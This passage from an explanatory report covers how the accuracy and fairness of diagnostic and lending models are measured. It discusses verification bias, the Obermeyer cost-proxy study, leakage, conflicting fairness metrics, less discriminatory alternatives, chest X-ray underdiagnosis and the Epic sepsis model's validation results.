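| Abnormal scan (100) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Normal scan (400) | 5 | 35 | 360 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. Both figures are misleading because most people with normal scans had no biopsy, including some whose cancer the scan missed. This verification bias makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low.

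The usual correction assumes that the patients who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. However, someone who has a biopsy after a normal scan may have had a lump or a family history of cancer. In that case, the correction overestimates the number of missed cancers and lowers the sensitivity too much.

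The corrected estimate can also depend on very few patients. If biopsies had found one cancer among the 40 patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test and the true AUC was 0.75. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58, which is nearly useless, to 0.86, which is very good. If we assume nothing about the patients who had no biopsy, the true sensitivity in the table could be anywhere from 12% to 94%.

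Patients with normal results sometimes get a weaker check instead of none. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, described in the review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray test of the arteries, and doctors followed the other 74 for signs of a clot. If one of those 74 had a small clot that caused no symptoms, the scan would be wrongly counted as correct. According to the review, this arrangement should inflate both sensitivity and specificity, but according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, it can raise or lower them. The second view seems safer, since the effect depends on which mistakes the weaker check makes.

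In cancer screening, a woman with a clear mammogram counts as healthy until a cancer appears, so a study that stops early counts missed cancers as correct results and overstates sensitivity. This is largely why the AI in the NHS study had a sensitivity of 91% on one count and 54% on another. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) found that only seven of 13 studies had checked women with clear scans against a cancer registry. Longer follow-up can also cause errors. A tumour found three years later may not have been visible in the original image, and counting it as a miss understates sensitivity.

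Test sets can also contain too many clear-cut cases. If developers collect large, obvious cancers and scans from perfectly healthy people, they leave out the small tumours that lower sensitivity and the harmless lumps that lower specificity, so both measures come out too high. Adding more patients with the disease doesn't change either measure if the cases are otherwise typical, but it raises positive predictive value above its level in ordinary use, where the disease is rarer.

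Several of these faults can occur together. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* (2026) reviewed tests for thyroid lumps whose nature is unclear. Laboratory confirmation was generally available only for lumps that surgeons had removed, so the studies left out the many probably harmless lumps that doctors were only monitoring. The review concludes that the AI results are probably optimistic. But the harmless lumps that surgeons removed must have looked worrying, so specificity in ordinary patients could be higher than reported, even if predictive value is lower.

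### Predicting the wrong thing

Complete and accurate outcomes don't help if they measure the wrong thing. In the best-known case, US health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they also had its inputs and knew what it predicted.

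The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much their care would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims but not the patients' race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5%, Black patients' care cost $35,541 and white patients' cost $34,059. Because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number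 of chronic illnesses, even a perfect forecast of cost would have underestimated Black patients' needs. The paper suggests that poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination all reduced the care they received.

To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

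| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. People more often quote a larger rise from the same paper, from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who automatically qualified. That figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which could not have been known in advance, and none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem.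 Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company, demanding that it show the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment. The findings describe software from more than a decade ago and don't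 show how any current version behaves.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. That is true of a check against cost, but a comparison with chronic conditions exposed the fault. Such a comparison need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients to test a method for detecting a distorted target on the same problem.

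More inputs don't solve the problem, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that they can make it worse. Suppose a model that predicts cost also receives each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. Its cost forecasts improve, because people who live far away get less care, but it now ranks those people lower than equally sick people who live nearby. Lenders face a milder version of this problem when they choose what to predict. A borrower who sells a car to keep up the payments counts as a success if the target is default, but as a failure if the target is whether the borrower could afford the loan.

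### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a model's developers train or test it with information that won't be available when it makes a decision. One example in lending is the number of calls a borrower has had from the debt collection department. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, and the department called 90 of those who defaulted and nobody else. A model that used only the number of calls would have an AUC of 0.95 on these old records. New applicants have had no calls, so they would all get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

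Real leaks are usually harder to spot. A credit report downloaded today for a loan made in 2023 may already include the default. A model meant to warn of an infection may use an antibiotic prescription that a doctor wrote after suspecting one. A scan may show a marker that a surgeon placed during the biopsy. Leakage typically makes measured sensitivity and specificity too high. Testing on new cases may not reveal it, because the new records contain the same clue.

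Training and test data can also overlap, for example when scans of the same patient appear in both. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* warns that this can overstate accuracy compared with a test on outside data. An assessor can detect overlap by matching patient or borrower identities across the two sets. To check for leakage, the assessor needs to know when each input was recorded, so that they can rebuild each case as it stood at the moment of decision. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed the leakage check, since it used only claims from the year before the one it predicted.

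## How is unequal treatment measured, and why do the measures conflict?

A model with good overall accuracy can still make most of its mistakes about one group. Assessors can check for this in several ways, but a model that passes one check often fails another. Some of this conflict is mathematical, so better engineering can't remove it all.

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for loans. In group A, 200 would default if they got a loan, and in group B, 100 would, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. The lender refuses everyone the model flags.

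| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Not flagged, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 680 | 840 |

### Six measures and the complaints they answer

| Measure | Formula | Complaint | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate ratio | A's approval rate / B's approval rate | "People like me get fewer loans." | 76% | 88% |
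| Equal sensitivity | Flagged cases with the outcome / all cases with the outcome | "The system misses the disease more often in people like me." | 60% | 60% |
| Equal false positive rates | Flagged cases without the outcome / all cases without it | "I would have repaid, and lenders refuse people like me more often." | 15% | 6.7% |
| Equal predictive value | Flagged cases with the outcome / all flagged cases | "A flag on someone like me is more often wrong." | 50% | 50% |
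| Calibration within groups | Of the people given a score, the share who have the outcome | "The score overstates the risk of people like me." | Needs scores | Needs scores |
| Paired test | Pairs whose decision changes with the protected trait / all pairs | "They would have approved me if I were a man." | Needs reruns | Needs reruns |

The approval-rate ratio here is 76/88, or 0.86. This lender passes the four-fifths rule, a common convention that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) explains that the rule is a US guideline for employers and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt it. Many people who test lending models use the rule anyway.

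The ratio depends on which outcome the assessor counts. The lender approves group A 0.86 times as often as group B, but it refuses group A twice as often (24% against 12%). In real data from Lending Club, an online lender, Narla found that one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, yet the largest gap between income groups was only 2.4 percentage points. Researchers often treat a gap under 10 points as acceptable, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same predictions showed a problem if one used the ratio and the other used the gap.

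Approval rates are much easier to measure than false positive rates and sensitivity because they don't depend on the missing outcomes of refused applicants. But they can't show whether a lender approves one group less often because it turns away good borrowers or because that group's applicants are riskier.

Regulators also differ on whether a refusal is a harm. In a discussion paper, France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), contrasts customer-protection rules, which often protect people by having lenders refuse them loans, with the EU's AI Act, which puts more weight on the risk of excluding them.

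A paired test compares individuals instead of groups. The assessor runs the same application twice, changing only one trait, such as the applicant's sex, and counts how often the decision flips. If the model never receives the applicant's sex, no decision will flip, so passing the test is uninformative. A more useful test also changes details that often go with the trait, but someone has to decide which ones to change. Part-time work, for example, is associated with being a woman, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan.

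*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applied this idea to a classifier trained on census income records. Details associated with sex raised the favoured sex's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered the other sex's scores by 8. An assessor can't easily do the same with a chest X-ray, because it has no single feature to switch. Language models are easier to test with paired inputs because they read names and free text.

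Passing a paired test doesn't guarantee equal group rates, or vice versa. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that a lender may have to treat similar individuals differently to equalise rates between groups.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

The model in the example has the same sensitivity and predictive value for both groups, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high for group A. This follows from the groups' different base rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the relationship in a few steps.

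In a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, the number of correct flags is *n* × *p* × sensitivity. If the positive predictive value is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the *n* × (1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

With a predictive value of 50%, the middle term is 1. The false positive rate is 0.2/0.8 × 0.6, or 15%, for group A and 0.1/0.9 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group B. Any model with this sensitivity and predictive value in both groups would have these two false positive rates.

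The lender can choose which measure to leave unequal. If it keeps sensitivity at 60% in both groups and brings both false positive rates to 10%, predictive value becomes 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so most flags in group B are wrong. If it keeps predictive value at 50% in both groups and brings both false positive rates to 6.7%, it catches 60% of the defaulters in group B but only 27% of those in group A.

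Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so even if the score had equal predictive value and equal sensitivity for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend, which widened the gap.

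Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. A model can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score for people without the outcome is also the same in both groups.

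In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*. If the average score is *x* for people without the outcome and *y* for people with it, then *p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same *p*. The only exception is a perfect model, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so *x*/(1 − *y*) is undefined.

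Accepting approximate rather than exact equality does not always resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. How much the conflict matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 11% and 10%, and the same sensitivity and predictive value as before, the false positive rates are 7.4% and 6.7%, a difference few people would object to.

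With base rates of 20% and 10%, the lender can at best divide the inequality between the two measures. If it accepts predictive values of 55% in group A and 45% in group B, the false positive rates become 12.3% and 8.1%, and the gap between them is about half what it was. Neither theorem determines whether this is close enough to equal treatment, because that is a judgment about harm.

The base rates are also measurements. A default rate depends partly on the interest rate, so a lender that charges one group more may cause some of the defaults it then observes.

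### A fair price or an equal approval rate

This conflict also appears in real loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits between groups on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, all from a US platform where software made every decision. If a lender prices risk correctly, every group's loans should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk.

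Default rates can mislead, which is one reason to measure profit instead. A lender might estimate risk perfectly and approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 8% and most in another have a risk of 2%, the first group's default rate will be about four times the second's, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. On this measure, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men. The researchers traced the differences partly to poor calibration. A model that did not use race or sex underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

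Giving the model applicants' race and sex fixed its calibration, but US law forbids lenders to do this. The change would also have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. An assessor who tests calibration would therefore conclude that the existing model favours Black borrowers, while one who tracks approval rates would conclude that the correction makes the model less fair.

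The study has three limits. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs. They also had to infer race and sex from names and other details. And a comparison of profits can't detect a lender that unfairly refuses some applicants and then prices the remaining loans correctly. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Bartlett and colleagues about mortgage prices, because the two studies cover different kinds of loan.

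### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The theorems don't prove that a particular lender's disparity is unavoidable. In US discrimination law, a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group has a "disparate impact", though regulators and courts have disagreed about whether credit law still covers it. A lender can defend such a rule as a business necessity. The other side can then propose a "less discriminatory alternative", a rule that serves the business equally well with less disparity.

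Developers can often choose from many such rules. Retraining a model on a slightly different sample may produce one that is equally accurate but wrong about different people. In the opening example, the model makes 300 mistakes. Another model might miss the same defaulters but wrongly flag 100 people in group A and 80 in group B, instead of 120 and 60. It would also make 300 mistakes, but the approval-rate ratio would rise from 0.86 to 0.91. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a model with less disparity than the one they started with.

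Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when equalising approval rates must reduce accuracy. If two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 80% of group A and 90% of group B would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those borrowers. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse 100 good borrowers in group B or approve 100 defaulters in group A. Even after refusing the 100, it would approve 94% of all good borrowers and no defaulters, which is far better than any real credit model. So a lender with an ordinary model can't argue that an equally accurate model with equal approval rates is mathematically impossible, although it may not be possible to find one in practice.

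A developer who tries enough models will also find one that looks fair on the available data only by luck. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule flexible enough to memorise individuals can reach perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another, yet be useless for new applicants. They therefore want courts to judge how an alternative model would probably perform on new people.

They also tested the search on census income data. They retrained a model up to 100 times, chose the version with the least disparity on one set of people, and tested that version on another set to check that the reduction held. Disparity fell on average, and performance didn't suffer.

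Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developed a rule for when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The developer sets a cost for training one more model and a value for each unit of disparity removed, and stops when the likely gain is no longer worth the cost. On public credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than 10 were enough. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender that has stopped retraining might still reduce disparity much further by changing the inputs or what the model predicts.

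In practice, lenders often use cruder methods to search for fairer models. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in US lending for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Most described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews evidence that this may not help, because the remaining inputs can stand in for the missing one. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best.

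A bank's organisation can also make unequal treatment harder to measure. Many lenders keep race and sex data from the people who build models, so that nobody can use them in a decision. As a result, some developers learned that they had to change their model without learning how. One lender let developers run an automatic bias estimate but limited the number of runs, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the applicants' demographics.

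Lenders disagree about when an alternative model with less disparity counts as "equally good". One interviewee had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another asked why a bank would let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but wouldn't accept the same loss to reduce disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three working standards. The alternative may have to come within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within the margin of error of its performance, or only beat the version the lender used before.

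These standards can give different answers for the same lender. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year.

| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
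| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing penalises a model in training whenever a second model can predict the applicant's group from the first model's output. It raised the ratio above 0.8, but its AUC was 2.7 points below the neural network's, which exceeds a two-point limit. If the lender had previously used the logistic regression, the same model would easily pass the third standard. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in training, reached a ratio of 0.85 with a loss of 1.1 AUC points and might pass both.

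Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That seems right for this lender, though the cost of fairness depends on how much more the lender loses to bad loans for each AUC point it gives up. The study defines the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and economic status together, so it can't show how the models treat either trait alone.

With the logistic regression, creditworthy people in that group did worse by 16.5 percentage points. This gap is more troubling than the approval ratio because it compares people who would repay, but differing base rates could also produce part of it. The finding that more complex models widen disparities may not generalise. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* summarises a large UK credit study that found machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making fairness worse.

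### Unrecorded race, small groups and thin files

Every group measure requires the assessor to know who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders report data on race, which researchers use, but the law stops lenders from collecting such data for most other loans. Assessors therefore usually infer race from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that contains 0.3% of the country's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. A Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live there, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 75%.

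Errors in these guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are white, and a tenth of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates are 65% and 78%. The measured ratio is then 0.83, so the lender passes the four-fifths test. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that inferred race can seriously understate disparities in practice, so the true gaps may be larger than the ones they found.

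Black and colleagues report that lenders became comfortable with BISG after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, indicated in a paper that they could use it. One engineer said that credit models are mostly tested for bias by race and sex because regulators had accepted that, although the law also protects other traits.

Small groups also make the measurements unstable. Narla tested models on 1,235 COMPAS defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. The largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. It fell to 0.296 when the calculation left out groups with fewer than 30 people. Leaving out small groups makes the measurement steadier, but then nobody checks how the system treats the people in them.

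The data may be less informative about some people than others. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that US credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically under-served groups, largely because their credit files contain less information.

Thin files can do harm even when base rates are equal. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% default rate, and their files contain so little information that the model gives everyone a score of 10%. At an 8% threshold, the lender refuses all 1,000, including 900 who would repay, whereas the loan model in the first section refuses 220 good borrowers at that threshold. At a 20% threshold, the lender approves everyone, including the 100 who will default. The lender can't identify who will repay by changing the threshold or making a fairness adjustment. It needs better information, such as records of rent payments.

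### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In diagnosis, the most serious complaint is usually about sensitivity, since a patient whom the system wrongly clears may not get treatment. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large US collections of X-rays, separately and then together (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). For each group, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

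In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. In another collection, from a research hospital with selective admission, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. That result is shaky because the test included only 37 images of patients over 80 with the relevant label.

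The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that the models called these patients healthy too often, rather than simply making more random errors about them. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the cause. A well-calibrated model with one threshold for everybody can produce the same pattern in any group with less disease, and disease was far less common among the patients under 20.

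The disparity reverses when measured by predictive value. When the model cleared a young patient or a woman, it was less likely to be wrong than when it cleared an older patient or a man. A hospital that wanted a clear result to be equally reliable for everyone would therefore be concerned about older patients, rather than the younger ones it would focus on if it wanted to miss the same share of sick patients in each group.

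The labels may also be biased. Software extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, so if doctors miss more disease in some groups, the labels contain those mistakes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) argues that noisy labels are probably not a major cause of the performance gaps, because radiologists were about equally uncertain across groups in one of the same collections. But a doctor can be confident and wrong, so this doesn't rule out a systematic bias. The study's largest reported gap was between racial groups, on a measure called AUPRC. AUPRC depends on how common disease is in each group, which varied substantially by race in these data, so that variation may explain part of the gap.

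Comparing a model with doctors on the same images gives better evidence. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 images, it roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs above 0.91. But its rates of missed disease differed more than the radiologists' did between men and women, between young and old patients, and between Black and white patients.

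In a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Some of the most extreme gaps come from few cases, such as a 100-point gap between age groups for breathing tubes, which were visible in just 163 images.

Yang and colleagues also found that the model's internal data predicted a patient's race with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists viewing the same images did little better than guessing. The model may therefore use race, but this doesn't prove that race causes the missed diagnoses.

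The choice of threshold also matters. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at rare findings, where a model can rank patients acceptably and still leave most of the sick ones below the threshold. Changes to scoring and thresholds cut the share of rare findings missed from 87% to 74%. The worst-served groups benefited too, but a 74% miss rate is still very bad.

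More varied training data has brought some progress. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports that training first on artificial X-rays reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 19.3% on average and raised a measure of overall accuracy by 6.5%. In the largest collection, the gap in underdiagnosis rates by sex and race fell from 26 percentage points to 21.

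### Equal because one group is worse off

A gap between two groups closes if the worse-off group improves or the better-off group gets worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the second outcome, known as "levelling down", and argues that many common fairness measures encourage it because they measure only the difference between groups.

Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 80 of 100 in another. If the hospital randomly ignores one in nine correct flags in the first group, sensitivity is 80% in both, but ten more people's cancers are missed and nobody's diagnosis improves. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that when a model separates sick from healthy people better in one group than in another, equalising the rates of both missed cases and false alarms may require this sort of deliberate randomness.

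Something similar happened with the Lending Club data. The model had flagged the poorest borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. After Narla applied a standard tool that sets different thresholds for different groups, it flagged both at almost the same rate. But the predicted default rate rose from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group, twice the true rate. Part of the rise occurred because the tool also optimized for a different accuracy target. Still, an assessor who saw only the ratio would have recorded a success, even though a lender using the new predictions would refuse far more people at every income level.

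Levelling down is easier to defend in lending than in diagnosis. A lender with a fixed sum to lend can approve more people in one group when it approves fewer in another, but missing a cancer in one patient doesn't help anyone else.

For medicine, *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends a minimum standard for every group rather than equality between groups. If the minimum sensitivity were 85%, the hospital in the example would have to find at least five more cancers in the second group, and missing cancers in the first would not help it meet the standard. A system that found 86% of cancers in one group and 99% in the other would also pass, so someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable when both groups meet the minimum.

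## Will a system that passed in one place work in another?

A test result describes how a system performed on cases from particular places and times. A hospital or lender that relies on someone else's result assumes its own cases are similar. Often they aren't, and the easiest difference to calculate is in the base rate.

Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. At a specialist clinic, 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The test flags 180 of them and 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so 180 of its 260 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 69%. A family doctor then uses the test on 1,000 patients, of whom only 10 have the disease. It flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but only 9 of its 108 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 8%.

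### Patients, equipment and records

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because some patients are harder to classify than others. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the US. The model's AUC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted. The emergency department sent patients home in about two-thirds of the visits, and most of these patients were probably easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. A hospital that used the model only on its wards would overestimate the model's performance if it relied on the 0.89.

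Results also depend on the equipment and on which data are collected. The NHS breast-screening AI recalled far more women on one type of scanner than on another. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large US telephone health survey dropped its questions about high blood pressure and cholesterol in 2024. Heart disease models built on the earlier answers lost two of their best predictors.

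A model may also rely on a clue that has nothing to do with the disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, and about 1% from the other. Ranking the images by institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. A neural network can identify the institution almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.82 at a third. Testing on more images from the original institutions couldn't expose the shortcut, because it worked on those images too.

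Drift is a change over time, either in the cases or in how their features relate to the outcome, that alters a system's performance. The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig described an expensive example in 2015, using US subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors, who saw only a few facts about each borrower, such as the credit score. This gave lenders less reason to consider anything else they knew. As a result, borrowers with a given credit score became riskier, and a default model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults in the later ones. A lender that checked only whether its applicants' scores looked normal could have missed the change.

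Developers can retrain a model to correct for drift only after someone notices it. US device makers can sometimes do this retraining under a plan that the FDA has approved in advance.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the records software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

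Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At their alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 could have changed a patient's treatment.

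Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It added that the model might have helped those 183 patients. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC.

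A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores for the same visits and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The Michigan test changed both the hospital and the definition, so it can't show how much of the drop came from moving the model.

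The model may also have used a shortcut, since its inputs included antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers there suspected some of the data reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing.

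Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Tufts Medicine in Boston without retraining it. The predictive values below are for thresholds that catch about 60% of sepsis cases, except in the first Michigan test, where the threshold caught 33%.

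| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Epic's own figures (two reports) | 2 | 0.83–0.88 | 14–20% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2, not retrained | 0.86 | 15% |

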